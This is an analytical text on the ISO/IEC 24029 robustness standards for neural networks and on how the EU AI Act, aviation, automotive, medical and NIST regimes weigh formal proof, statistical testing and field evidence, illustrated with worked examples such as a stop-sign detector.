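According to Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029, the three approaches are complementary, assessors combine them in practice, and statistical and empirical methods usually need to be used together. This is only advice, because Part 1 is a technical report and contains no requirements. Parts 2 and 3 do contain requirements, but only for formal and statistical assessment respectively, and they present combining methods as optional. A carmaker could therefore conform to Part 3 without proving anything about its stop-sign detector or testing it on the road in fog.

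CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, adopted Part 1 without changing its text. CEN approved it on 17 December 2023, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Part 1 is still a technical report, so its adoption created no requirements.

Europe seems to have adopted Part 1, the overview, but not Part 2, the standard with requirements, though the evidence is not conclusive. The European AI committee collaborated on Part 2, and the British edition of ISO/IEC's 2022 draft carried the letters "EN", which mark a European standard. The published British edition does not carry them, and neither does the Swedish one, SIS's *Artificiell intelligens (AI)* (2024).

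Work on Part 3 began in August 2023, the month Part 2 appeared, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, a project record from the German standards body DIN. National bodies collected comments on the draft in early 2026, and the Finnish consultation on the ISO/IEC text closed on 6 April. The committee can still change a draft after such comments, and it is unclear whether ISO/IEC has since published a final version.

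### Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

Parts 2 and 3 both describe robustness using four properties. The two-unit network we verified by hand, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, illustrates the first three. As before, each input may vary by up to 0.2 from 0.5.

*Stability* is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. ISO/IEC allows assessors to express it in two ways. They can check whether a stated limit holds, such as $y$ staying above 0, which it does here because its minimum is 0.2. They can also find the largest domain on which the limit holds, which here is any variation below 0.25. ISO/IEC recommends a stability criterion for any network that makes decisions, such as a classifier. It does not recommend one for chaotic systems, where a tiny change in the input properly leads to a very different output, although assessors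 can still use it to compare networks there.

*Sensitivity* is the extent to which the output varies. Over the same inputs, $y$ ranges from 0.2 to 1.4, and at the centre it is 1. If the specification let $y$ move by no more than 0.5 from its central value, the network would fail, although it is stable in the sense that $y$ stays positive. According to a note in the published definition, a more sensitive network is *less* likely to change its output when the input changes in an informative way. ISO/IEC's 2022 draft had *more* likely, which fits the definition, so the published note is probably a mistake.

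*Relevance* ranks the inputs by their influence on the output. At (0.6, 0.5) the small network computes $3x_2 - x_1$, so $x_2$ has three times as much influence as $x_1$. At (0.4, 0.5) it computes $x_1 + x_2$, so the two inputs have equal influence. For the stop-sign camera, a relevance analysis might show that the network recognises signs partly by the white line painted on the road in front of them. Such a network could do well on every test photograph but fail at a junction where the line has worn away.

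The Part 3 draft warns that a relevance result is valid for only one input at a time, as the small network shows. It also notes that interpreting each result involves "(subjective) human intervention", and that generalising from many such interpretations amplifies their bias. Part 1 distinguishes empirical methods from statistical ones by their use of subjective assessment, yet relevance appears in the Part 3 draft, which covers statistical methods.

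*Reachability* is whether a system that acts repeatedly can end up in a given set of states. For the car, the dangerous state would be entering the junction without having stopped. Suppose the detector misses 8% of foggy images, the car takes ten images as it approaches, and one detection is enough to make it brake. If the misses are independent, the car runs the sign about once in 90 billion approaches. If the misses occur together because a patch of thick fog spoils all ten images, it runs the sign in 8% of approaches. The error rate on single images is the same in both cases, so reachability has to be tested on whole sequences.

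The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. A collision-avoidance system that chooses among five advisories 30 times in a row can produce $5^{30}$, or about $10^{21}$, sequences. Many of these would never occur, but the rest are still too many to simulate. The Part 3 draft therefore recommends statistical methods for this purpose only when the number of possible outputs is small enough.

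Parts 2 and 3 share these four terms but require different evidence for them. A stability criterion in Part 2 applies to the whole domain, so a set of examples is not enough to show that it is met. In Part 3, a targeted test of stability succeeds if the share of failed test cases is below a threshold. The small network fails on 1.85% of its inputs when they may vary by 0.3, so it is not stable under Part 2. An assessor who measured that rate under Part 3, with a threshold of 5%, would have to consider it robust in this respect. A supplier that advertises "stability according to ISO/IEC 24029" should say which part it used.

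### Checks from the first plan to retirement

Parts 2 and 3 both spread the assessment over the life of a system, but Part 3 starts earlier and ends later.

| Stage | Part 2 (formal) | Part 3 draft (statistical) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | – | Specify perturbations, metrics and thresholds |
| Design and development | Identify the features that the network recognises; check separability | Describe the data; set any missing thresholds |
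| Verification and validation | Cover parts of the input domain; measure the impact of perturbations | Test each part of the domain against its threshold |
| Deployment | Examine changes in arithmetic and in the order of calculations | Check that such changes do not breach the thresholds |
| Operation | Check robustness on the domain of operation; track changes | Regularly collect new data and apply the same thresholds |
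| Re-evaluation and retirement | – | Repeat the earlier assessments; make a final one |

The requirement to test each part of the domain separately is useful because an overall average can hide a failure in one part. Suppose a detector misses 2% of signs in clear weather and 12% in fog, and 5% of encounters with a sign happen in fog. Its overall miss rate is only 2.5%, but it fails a separate limit of 10% for fog. The assessor still has to decide how to divide the domain, and ISO/IEC requires a justification for any such division so that nobody can mask poor results in fog by grouping them with results in light drizzle.

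Assessors also have to test perturbations separately where possible and then in "meaningful combinations". Ten perturbations give 45 possible pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, so assessors need considerable judgement to decide which are meaningful. For example, fog at dusk is a more obvious choice than snow on a hot afternoon.

The draft requires tests on both new and old data for networks that keep learning after release. A detector that has learned to handle coastal fog may have got worse in city traffic, and a test on only the newest data would not reveal this.

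### Setting the threshold first

The Part 3 draft requires the organisation to set thresholds for performance drops, targeted tests and failure probabilities before the assessment. The organisation must take account of the task, the domain, the particular use and existing good practice when choosing them, and justify its choices in its documentation.

However, the rule has a gap, because an organisation that sets no threshold at inception can set one during development, based on a "baseline performance evaluation". Suppose an early version of the detector misses 12% of signs in fog. Its makers could then choose a limit of 15%, explain that this is realistic for current technology, and pass. They would have set the threshold before the official assessment, as the draft requires, but after seeing roughly what their network could do. A limit derived from the braking system and the traffic at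 junctions would be more meaningful, because it would not depend on the network.

The draft sets no threshold values and no minimum number of test cases. That is reasonable for a document that covers speech recognisers as well as cars, but two companies can conform to it with very different levels of risk.

The Part 3 draft is less strict than the Part 1 overview in accounting for chance. Part 1 describes the decision on robustness as the result of an appropriate statistical test. Under the Part 3 draft, a system "shall be considered robust" if the measured value is below the threshold. A detector with 16 misses in 200 (8%) would therefore meet a 10% limit, because the draft does not require the whole confidence interval to lie below it.

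### The five methods of Part 3

The draft describes five kinds of statistical assessment.

| Method | What the assessor measures | How the assessor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Difference between scores in expected and unexpected conditions | Drop below a threshold |
| Targeted test | Share of test cases with the wrong response to a known perturbation | Failure rate below a threshold |
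| Separability | Estimated smallest perturbation that changes the decision | Comparison between models |
| Statistical reliability engineering | Probability that a random perturbation breaks the property | Probability below a critical level |
| Curvature | How curved the surface formed by the outputs is | Comparison between models |

Measuring the drop in performance is most useful for conditions outside the intended domain. Targeted tests suit perturbations that engineers understand well enough to model. In one ISO/IEC example, testers add a positive phrase to the end of a text and check that a sentiment classifier does not become noticeably less confident that the text is positive. They don't need to know the sentiment of the original text.

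Separability methods need more explanation. Let $g(x)$ be the score for "stop sign" minus the highest score for any other label. If $g$ changes by at most $L$ for each unit by which the inputs change, then no perturbation smaller than

$$r = \frac{g(x)}{L}$$

can change the decision. Computing $L$ exactly is hard for a large network, so the method in the draft estimates it by sampling how steep $g$ is at nearby points and extrapolating to the steepest with extreme value theory.

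The small network shows how sampling too narrowly can overestimate $r$. At (0.4, 0.5) the output is 0.9. If the tester samples only points within 0.05 of that input, $y$ is always $x_1 + x_2$. Changing both inputs by a small amount then changes $y$ by at most twice that amount, so $L$ appears to be 2 and $r$ comes out at 0.45. But a perturbation of 0.275 already brings the output down to 0, at (0.675, 0.225). The network is twice as steep where $x_1 > x_2$, a region the tester did not sample. The correct $L$ of 4 gives a valid bound of 0.225.

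An estimated lower bound can therefore be higher than the true value. If the error is similar for several networks, the estimates can still rank them correctly, so it makes sense to use the method only for comparison. The draft uses "should" for this restriction, so a company that reported such an estimate as an absolute result would be ignoring a recommendation, not breaching a requirement.

The same restriction applies to curvature, which is only informative for comparing networks that also do their task well. The idea is that real data lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, and that a robust network maps this surface to a simple, fairly flat one. But a network that gives the same output for every image produces the flattest result.

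Under reliability engineering, the draft includes two techniques that do not produce the probability of a violation, which its decision rule requires the assessor to compare with the critical level. One measures the entropy of the network's output probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, and treats low entropy across all predictions as a sign of robustness. A detector that misses a sign in fog and assigns 99% probability to its answer has an entropy of 0.08 bits, while one that correctly reports the sign with 60% probability has an entropy of 0.97 bits. By this measure, the first detector appears much more robust. The other technique, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random parts of the network in repeated runs and measures how much the answers vary. It has the same weakness, because the answers can agree and all be wrong.

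The draft also suggests cross-validation, in which developers split the data into, say, five parts and train five networks, each tested on a different part left out of its training. If all five score about the same, the training procedure is not very sensitive to changes in its data. But the car will probably run a sixth network, trained on all the data, so developers must test that one too. ISO/IEC calls the method a rough estimate.

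### Can sampling explore the entire input space?

In its section on reliability engineering, the Part 3 draft contrasts sampling with formal verification. It states that statistical approaches are not sound but "can explore the entire input space and provide counter ...". They can provide counter-examples, but they can explore the entire input space only in a weak sense.

If "explore" means trying every input, it is possible only for tiny inputs. A four-pixel greyscale image has $256^4$, or 4.3 billion, possible versions. Testing 1,000 a second would take 50 days, and adding a fifth pixel would extend this to 35 years. Random sampling is an inefficient way to try every input because it repeats some of them. After 4.3 billion random draws, about 37% of the four-pixel images would still be untested.

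A more defensible meaning is that any input could be tested. If the input model gives every image some chance of being drawn, sampling could in principle find any failure, and the estimated failure probability applies to the whole distribution. This is an advantage over a proof that covers only a tiny neighbourhood. But sampling can still miss rare failures. If one input in a trillion fails, a billion random tests have a 0.1% chance of finding one. The draft also presents this method as a way to evaluate *local* robustness, so in practice testers often test only inputs close to a single photograph.

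Other passages in the series are more cautious. The draft's introduction calls the input space "hard to explore exhaustively" and describes only a wide exploration of it. On reachability, ISO/IEC concedes that testers can miss sequences that lead to a dangerous state, and that the probability of those sequences is hard to assess. An accurate wording would have been "can sample from the entire input space".

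The draft's introduction also describes formal methods slightly too narrowly, associating them with "locally varying conditions". Part 2 covers global properties as well, which hold for every possible input, and ISO/IEC gives air-traffic collision avoidance as an example.

### Attacks and monitoring count as statistical

Part 3 extends the statistical category to two kinds of evidence that many readers would call empirical, one of which is the attack-based test. ISO/IEC measures adversarial robustness by the share of inputs that the network misclassifies when an attacker may change them by up to a fixed amount. Its examples of attacks include the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, and projected gradient descent, which takes many small ones.

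A confidence interval for such a test covers only uncertainty about the images, not the possibility that a better attack exists. The draft does not require testers to use the strongest known attack or to adapt it to the network's defences. A network whose defence only hides the gradient could therefore pass, and the draft's wording would require the assessor to consider it robust in this respect. A buyer should therefore require an adaptive attack in the contract.

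The draft of Part 3 also covers monitoring in operation. The operator has to collect representative data regularly, more often for high-risk uses, and check them against the thresholds from validation. If a carmaker's engineers record 1,000 encounters with road signs in fog before launch, they are running a field trial, which Part 1 classes as empirical. If they record the same encounters a year later and apply the old threshold, the work is a statistical assessment under Part 3. The evidence is equally good in both cases, and in both the team has to find the signs that the camera missed without anyone noticing, for which the draft offers no method.

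### Writing down what the system should do

In Part 2, the assessor has to define the input set, the output set and the stability property before starting any proof. In Part 3, some methods need such a specification of the expected behaviour, while others do not because the data can capture the expectations implicitly.

Suppose that in 30 of 1,000 foggy photographs the stop sign is so faint that people disagree about whether they can see it. One annotator labels these images "stop sign" because she knows the junction, another labels them "no stop sign" because nothing is recognisable, and a third discards them. Each has made a different decision about what the detector should do at the limit of visibility. If the detector reports no sign in any of the 30, the first annotator's labels produce 30 misses, the second's produce 30 correct answers, and the third's leave the images out of the score.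 An engineer who writes a formal specification has to make this decision before the test, whereas annotators can make it while labelling a dataset without anyone noticing.

Implicit expectations also have an advantage, because requiring a full specification for every test would exclude the worthwhile comparison of sepsis alarms between hospitals. The draft always requires organisations to document the domain of use and the circumstances they are testing, but it requires a detailed description of the expected response only if the chosen method depends on it.

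### No part on empirical methods

The series appears to have no published or planned part on empirical methods. In one sentence of the Part 3 draft, ISO/IEC mentions formal, statistical and empirical assessment schemes, citing Part 2 for the formal kind but nothing for the empirical kind. It would probably have cited a document on empirical methods if one had been under way.

For field trials, panels of raters and benchmarks, the series offers only the overview, whose section on empirical methods is about three pages long. The overview is informative, not normative, so a company cannot claim that its field trial conforms to ISO/IEC 24029. The series sets no requirements for how many raters to recruit, when to stop a trial or how to look for missed failures. A hospital that buys a screening system has to write its own conditions into the contract, and two hospitals may write very different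 ones.

One reason not to write a Part 4 is that a trial of a screening program in a clinic has little in common with a trial of a car on a public road, so a document that covered both might consist mostly of generalities. Another is that medicine already has detailed rules for trials, and Part 1 refers to one of them, ISO 14155, for what a testing protocol should contain. But relying on existing rules leaves gaps in fields without an established set, such as message translation and the sorting of job applications by software.

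Some of the rules in Part 3 would suit an empirical test just as well. A panel of raters can use a threshold set and justified beforehand, and a field trial can report results separately for each part of the domain. Another project, ISO/IEC 42119-3, covers the verification and validation of AI systems more broadly, including simulation and evaluation as well as formal methods. It might fill part of the gap, but its final draft went back to the committee in October 2025.

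## How regulators and sector standards weigh the three approaches

ISO/IEC 24029 sets no threshold values and has no part on field trials, so a company usually has to find out what evidence it needs from the law or its industry's standards. Aviation rules recognise formal proof, medical regulators want results from patients, and the European Union's AI Act prescribes no method.

### The EU AI Act

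Most of the duties in the AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or AI in certain medical devices. Its main rule on robustness, *Article 15*, requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, including those that arise from interaction with people.

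Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical limit and specifies no test, so a provider (the company that puts the system on the market) could support its claim of robustness with error rates, a proof or a trial. The article does not mention formal proof, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so lawmakers evidently expected providers to measure something.

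The provider's instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 also requires them to state the level of robustness that the provider tested and any known circumstances that could affect it. A hospital that buys a sepsis alarm should therefore be able to read which conditions the provider tested, but those conditions may not resemble the hospital's own.

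Article 15 also accepts a backup or fail-safe plan as a way to achieve robustness. The specialists who came to review rejected images in the Thai eye clinics would count as such a backup.

The article covers adversarial examples in its paragraph on cybersecurity, whereas ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods counts resistance to attack as a form of robustness. European standards writers follow the Act and cover adversarial examples in a separate cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. A supplier's robustness file may therefore contain no results from attack tests, and a buyer who wants them has to ask for the security file.

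### The missing European standard

The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, which are European standards that the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows one can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. The Commission's request for AI standards lists accuracy and robustness as separate items, according to StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*.

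CEN and CENELEC at first covered both in one draft, prEN 18229-2. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* dates the project to May 2025 and says it contains high-level requirements for all sectors, with a method for adapting them to particular applications. The comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), a record from the Serbian standards institute (ISS).

The committee then seems to have split the draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 2 as a standard on transparency, and on 4 August 2026 DIN recorded new projects for Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. It is unclear how much of the earlier text will remain in the new parts.

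The European committee declined to develop the standards on trustworthiness and risk management jointly with ISO/IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). ISO's AI standards generally help organisations manage their own risks, while a harmonised standard has to help an authority decide whether a product may be sold.

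A general standard may leave much unresolved even once it is published. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that assessing robustness requires specifying which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which perturbations the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). The answers depend on the use, the data and the model. The paper finds that the planned standards are too general to offer the range of technical options the Commission asked for, and proposes several layers of standards, with the more specific ones tied to context.

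Meanwhile, companies have only provisional guidance. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, is not legally binding and is meant as a stopgap. It refers readers to prEN 18229-2, the draft that the committee has apparently since divided.

The delay led lawmakers to postpone the duties themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, cites delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. The requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

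A company that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can also keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new duties, provided that the design does not change significantly. A sepsis alarm first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay outside Article 15, even though an identical alarm first sold that September would have to comply. This gives the maker of the older alarm a reason not to replace its network with a more robust one, since a significant change would end the exemption.

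A missing standard can also determine who carries out the assessment. Under the amended Article 43, makers of some regulated products may do the assessment themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards, or substitutes issued by the Commission, that cover all the requirements for high-risk systems. If robustness is the one requirement without a standard, the maker needs an outside assessor.

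### Permission to test on the public

Article 60 of the AI Act permits but doesn't require providers to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before selling it, if they follow a testing plan. The article originally covered only the uses listed in the Act itself, but the European Union has now extended it to AI in medical devices and several other kinds of regulated product.

Participants have to give informed consent beforehand, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* explains. Article 60 limits a test to six months, extendable once by another six months. A trial with a two-year follow-up, like the Swedish mammography study, would exceed this limit, so researchers have to run such trials under separate medical law or on products already on the market.

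Consent is impractical when cameras scan everyone in a street. The Act therefore lets police test without consent when asking for it would make the test impossible, but only if the test has no negative effect on the people involved. London's early face-recognition trials would breach this condition because officers stopped people by mistake.

Cars and aircraft fall under separate EU laws, and most of the AI Act does not apply to them directly. The EU plans to write requirements corresponding to Article 15 into those laws "in due course". Until then, the makers of the stop-sign camera have no direct duty under Article 15. A new Article 60a lets each member state allow road trials that check a system against those future requirements, if the state first adopts a framework for them (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 60a AI Act*).

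Observation becomes compulsory only after a high-risk system goes on sale, when Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to run a monitoring programme. The Digital Omnibus dropped a plan for a binding monitoring template and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Providers could therefore monitor similar systems quite differently.

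### Aviation

Aviation has the strictest numerical target. For large aeroplanes, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing cannot demonstrate such a rate for software, so the rules control how engineers develop and verify it. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, assigns each program a level according to how serious its failure would be. Level A, for catastrophic failures, has 71 objectives for planning, development and checking, and level D has 26, but none of these objectives requires a measured failure rate.

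A supplement from 2011, DO-333, lets applicants use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. Applicants must justify that the method is sound and state every assumption behind it. They must still run some tests on the actual computer, because a proof about source code does not establish that the program works on a particular chip. Neural network verification has the same problem when the deployed network rounds numbers differently from the verified one.

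DO-178C fits neural networks badly because it calls for engineers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement, and nobody can trace a single weight to the requirement that the camera should find a runway. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops vision systems for aircraft, proposed a W-shaped process as a solution and describe it in their report *CoDANN II* (2021). Ordinary software development is often drawn as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and verification on the way up. The W adds a second dip, in which engineers manage the data, train the network and verify the result. An independent check of the data and the learning follows.

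In a 2021 presentation, NASA listed the lack of robustness guarantees among the challenges that EASA's first guidelines addressed, along with the difficulty of showing that a network has no "unintended function". NASA also noted that some of its own techniques worked only for ReLU networks.

EASA has since set out its expectations in a concept paper, now in its second issue, which covers systems that assist people and systems that work in a team with them. The paper divides a model's robustness into stability, which concerns small changes in the input, and performance in adverse conditions. The applicant must also define the operational design domain, the conditions under which the AI component must work as expected. Werner (2026) explains in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that this domain also guides the selection and preparation of data.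 If the domain includes fog, for instance, the developers need foggy images.

EASA funded or joined two studies to find out how applicants could meet these objectives. The two-year MLEAP project produced a grid for selecting methods to check whether a dataset is complete, represents the intended domain and includes rare "corner cases". According to the project report published by EASA, the researchers tested the tools and methods in practice. The project's wider aim, according to an EASA presentation, was to speed up certification by finding concrete ways of showing compliance.

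The other study, ForMuLA, examined formal methods with Collins Aerospace, using a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts. Proving properties of this network is much easier than it would be for one that detects runways in camera images.

The concept paper is guidance, but in 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications on trustworthy AI in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. These would adapt the AI Act's requirements to aviation. Unmanned Airspace reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to individual areas such as aircraft design. The framework currently excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA also intends to limit how critical the functions of AI systems may be at first.

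A joint American and European industry group has been working on its own development standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still in draft in 2025. Until it is ready, an applicant has to agree with the authority, case by case, on what counts as sufficient evidence.

### Road vehicles

For cars, the most relevant standard is ISO 21448, from 2022. It deals with hazards that occur although nothing has broken, such as when a camera that works as designed misses a stop sign in fog. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and drive or simulate many more situations to find unknown ones. The manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and derives a validation target from it, such as a distance to drive without an incident.

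ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI components. It calls for a structured argument that the component is safe enough, supported by evidence about its data, training and tests. It doesn't set a single error rate for all cars.

The United Nations body that sets vehicle regulations recommends several kinds of evidence for automated driving. Inspectors audit the manufacturer's safety management, and testers run the system through scenarios in simulation, on a track and on public roads. After approval, the manufacturer reports what happens in use. Each method compensates for a weakness of another. Simulation covers many scenarios but may be unrealistic, track tests are realistic but few, and road tests cover only what happens to occur that day. Formal proof is not a separate part of this scheme, though a manufacturer could include one in the audit documents.

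### Medicine and the NIST framework

Medical regulators rely much more on trials with patients. When the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first AI system for diabetic eye disease in 2018, it also created a rule for later products of the same type. The maker has to report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals, and test the software under the expected conditions of use. Statisticians must have a good reason to treat several images from one patient as independent. The maker must also measure how much the results vary with the user and the camera.

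That last requirement is a robustness test, although the rule does not use that term. Such a test could have revealed some of the problems in the Thai clinics in advance. The rule also requires a training programme for the people who take the pictures and a test of whether the training works.

European guidance on medical software distinguishes technical performance, meaning whether the software processes its inputs correctly, from clinical performance, meaning whether the output is useful for the intended patients. Good results on a fixed dataset can provide much of the evidence for technical performance, but usually not enough for clinical performance.

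In the United States, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework applies to all sectors but is voluntary. It recommends that organisations test systems under conditions similar to those in which they will be used, document how far the results generalise and involve assessors who did not build the system. A later NIST programme, ARIA, combines model testing, red teaming (people trying to provoke failures) and field testing with ordinary users. NIST sets no acceptance threshold for robustness in either.

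The table compares what the main regimes ask for.

| | Statistical measurement | Formal proof | Field evidence and expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Accuracy and its metrics declared; other methods left to standards | Not mentioned in Article 15 | Trials optional before sale; monitoring compulsory afterwards |
| Aviation | Data checks and performance tests | May replace some software tests under DO-333 | Tests of the installed system; monitoring in service |
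| UN approach for automated cars | Scenario tests in simulation and on a track | No separate role | Audit, road tests and reports from use |
| US rule for retinal software | Sensitivity, specificity and confidence intervals | Not required | Clinical test under expected conditions of use |
| NIST framework | Recommended | Neither required nor excluded | Recommended |

### Why the requirements differ

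Some of the disagreement comes from how robustness is defined. ISO/IEC defines it as maintaining performance under "any circumstances", EASA under all *foreseeable* conditions, and NIST under "a variety of circumstances". Article 15 refers to resilience to errors and faults, including those inside the system. A failed internet connection at an eye clinic is therefore a robustness problem under Article 15, but testing the neural network on blurred photographs would not reveal it. EASA's wording is the easiest to turn into a test plan, because the applicant can list the conditions and the authority can object that one is missing.

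The tolerable failure rate also varies widely. At an average of 25 miles an hour, American drivers cause about one death per 3.7 million hours of driving. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is about 270 times as strict, and it applies to each possible catastrophic failure separately. The trial behind the first American eye-screening system aimed for a sensitivity of only 85%, so the software could miss 15 of every 100 patients with the disease. This can be reasonable when many patients would otherwise not be examined at all and can be screened again the next year.

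These rates largely determine which method regulators use. A trial with 900 patients can usefully estimate a sensitivity of 85%, but no test can confirm that a system meets aviation's limit, so aviation regulators must rely on strict procedures and, where possible, proof.

Formal proof requires a domain that can be defined mathematically, which is possible for the ACAS Xu networks but not for a hospital's patients. The ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods describes two ways to determine what a system must withstand. In the top-down process, engineers break the intended domain down into conditions such as weather, lighting and roads. In the bottom-up process, they start with perturbations seen in real data, including failures in the field. EASA's design domain is mainly a top-down tool. A hospital that discovers after installation that its sepsis alarm reacts badly to a new laboratory procedure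 is working from the bottom up.

Ethics and cost also limit what regulators can ask for. Patients can decide whether to join a medical trial after reading about it, and long-established committees review the plan, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of a test car hasn't agreed to take part in a test. It therefore makes sense for the UN approach to use simulation and track tests alongside road tests, and for Article 60 to make real-world testing optional. A large trial may also be unaffordable for a rare disease or a small company, even if it would be ethical.

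Reproducibility matters most when somebody outside the company has to repeat the test. In European car approval, an authority or its technical service carries out or witnesses the tests, so it needs a fixed procedure. The US drug regulator usually reviews a manufacturer's trial without repeating it, and can accept a study that nobody could rerun exactly if the protocol and records are sound. This weakens the case for ranking methods by reproducibility alone. The UN's audit depends on the inspectors' judgement, but it may be the only part of the assessment that uncovers a badly managed test programme.

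Regulators also differ in whether they use process rules or numerical limits. A process rule, such as "define the domain and justify the threshold", works for many products and lasts longer as technology changes, but a company can follow it and still choose a weak threshold. A numerical limit is easier to enforce and treats competitors alike, but it can be wrong for a new product or encourage developers to optimise for the test. Aviation regulators set a numerical limit for the aircraft and process rules for its software.

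### Do the documents simply divide the work?

Many of these differences are compatible. The European Union describes the AI Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it, because the Act covers risks specific to AI, including poor robustness. A carmaker could likewise test its neural network using the ISO/IEC 24029 series, build a safety argument for the AI component with ISO/PAS 8800, analyse the braking function with ISO 21448 and submit the whole car for approval under UN rules. Each step concerns a different object, so evidence missing from one document wasn't necessarily judged worthless. ISO/IEC 24029, for example, has no rules for road tests because other documents deal with cars.

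This view explains most of the table. It would be odd for a medical rule to require formal proof when nobody can specify the patients mathematically, or for DO-333 to discuss patient trials. The view also fits the recommendation in *Lost in Vagueness* for layers of increasingly specific standards.

But the division of labour between the AI Act and product law is not always clear. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery out of the group of products directly subject to the Act's high-risk rules because those rules might overlap with machinery law. It also allows the Commission to limit parts of the Act, including Article 15, where product law already gives equal or better protection.

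The acceptance threshold is a more serious problem, because each document can leave another to set it. The AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness and relies on standards for the details. The European standard does not exist yet, and the draft it grew out of was meant to contain only high-level requirements. The ISO/IEC draft requires the organisation to set and justify its own threshold. If the new European standard does the same, the manufacturer will decide what "appropriate" means, subject to the judgement of whoever checks its reasons. A medical regulator may then insist on a particular sensitivity for a sepsis alarm, but no comparable regulator oversees software that sorts job applications.

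### A car that meets one standard and breaches another

Two of the documents can lead to different verdicts on the same car. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. Its original version says that the system "shall avoid" a collision with a slower vehicle that cuts in, if that vehicle has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is greater than

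$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v$ is the difference in speed. The formula follows from simple mechanics. During a delay of 0.35 seconds, the car closes the gap by $0.35v$. If it then brakes at 6 m/s², it closes the gap by a further $v^2/12$ before the speeds match. Dividing the total distance by $v$ gives the required time. For a speed difference of 10 metres a second, this is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres.

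Suppose a realistic simulation shows the car colliding in one of every 1,000 cut-ins that meet these conditions, because the camera occasionally recognises the other vehicle too late. The car breaches the regulation, which does not allow even a small failure rate.

Under ISO 21448, the verdict depends on how often such cut-ins happen. If the car meets one every 100,000 hours of driving, it will have such a collision once every 100 million hours. A manufacturer that justified a limit of one collision every 10 million hours could accept this risk, and an assessor who agreed with the limit would have to accept the result.

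A manufacturer can satisfy both documents by improving the car until it meets the stricter one, and where the UN regulation applies, it has to. The two documents still lead to different verdicts on whether the unimproved car is safe enough. A track test would probably not expose the problem, because if the testers staged 20 such cut-ins, they would have about a 2% chance of seeing at least one collision. The car would therefore most likely be approved unless someone examined the simulation results.
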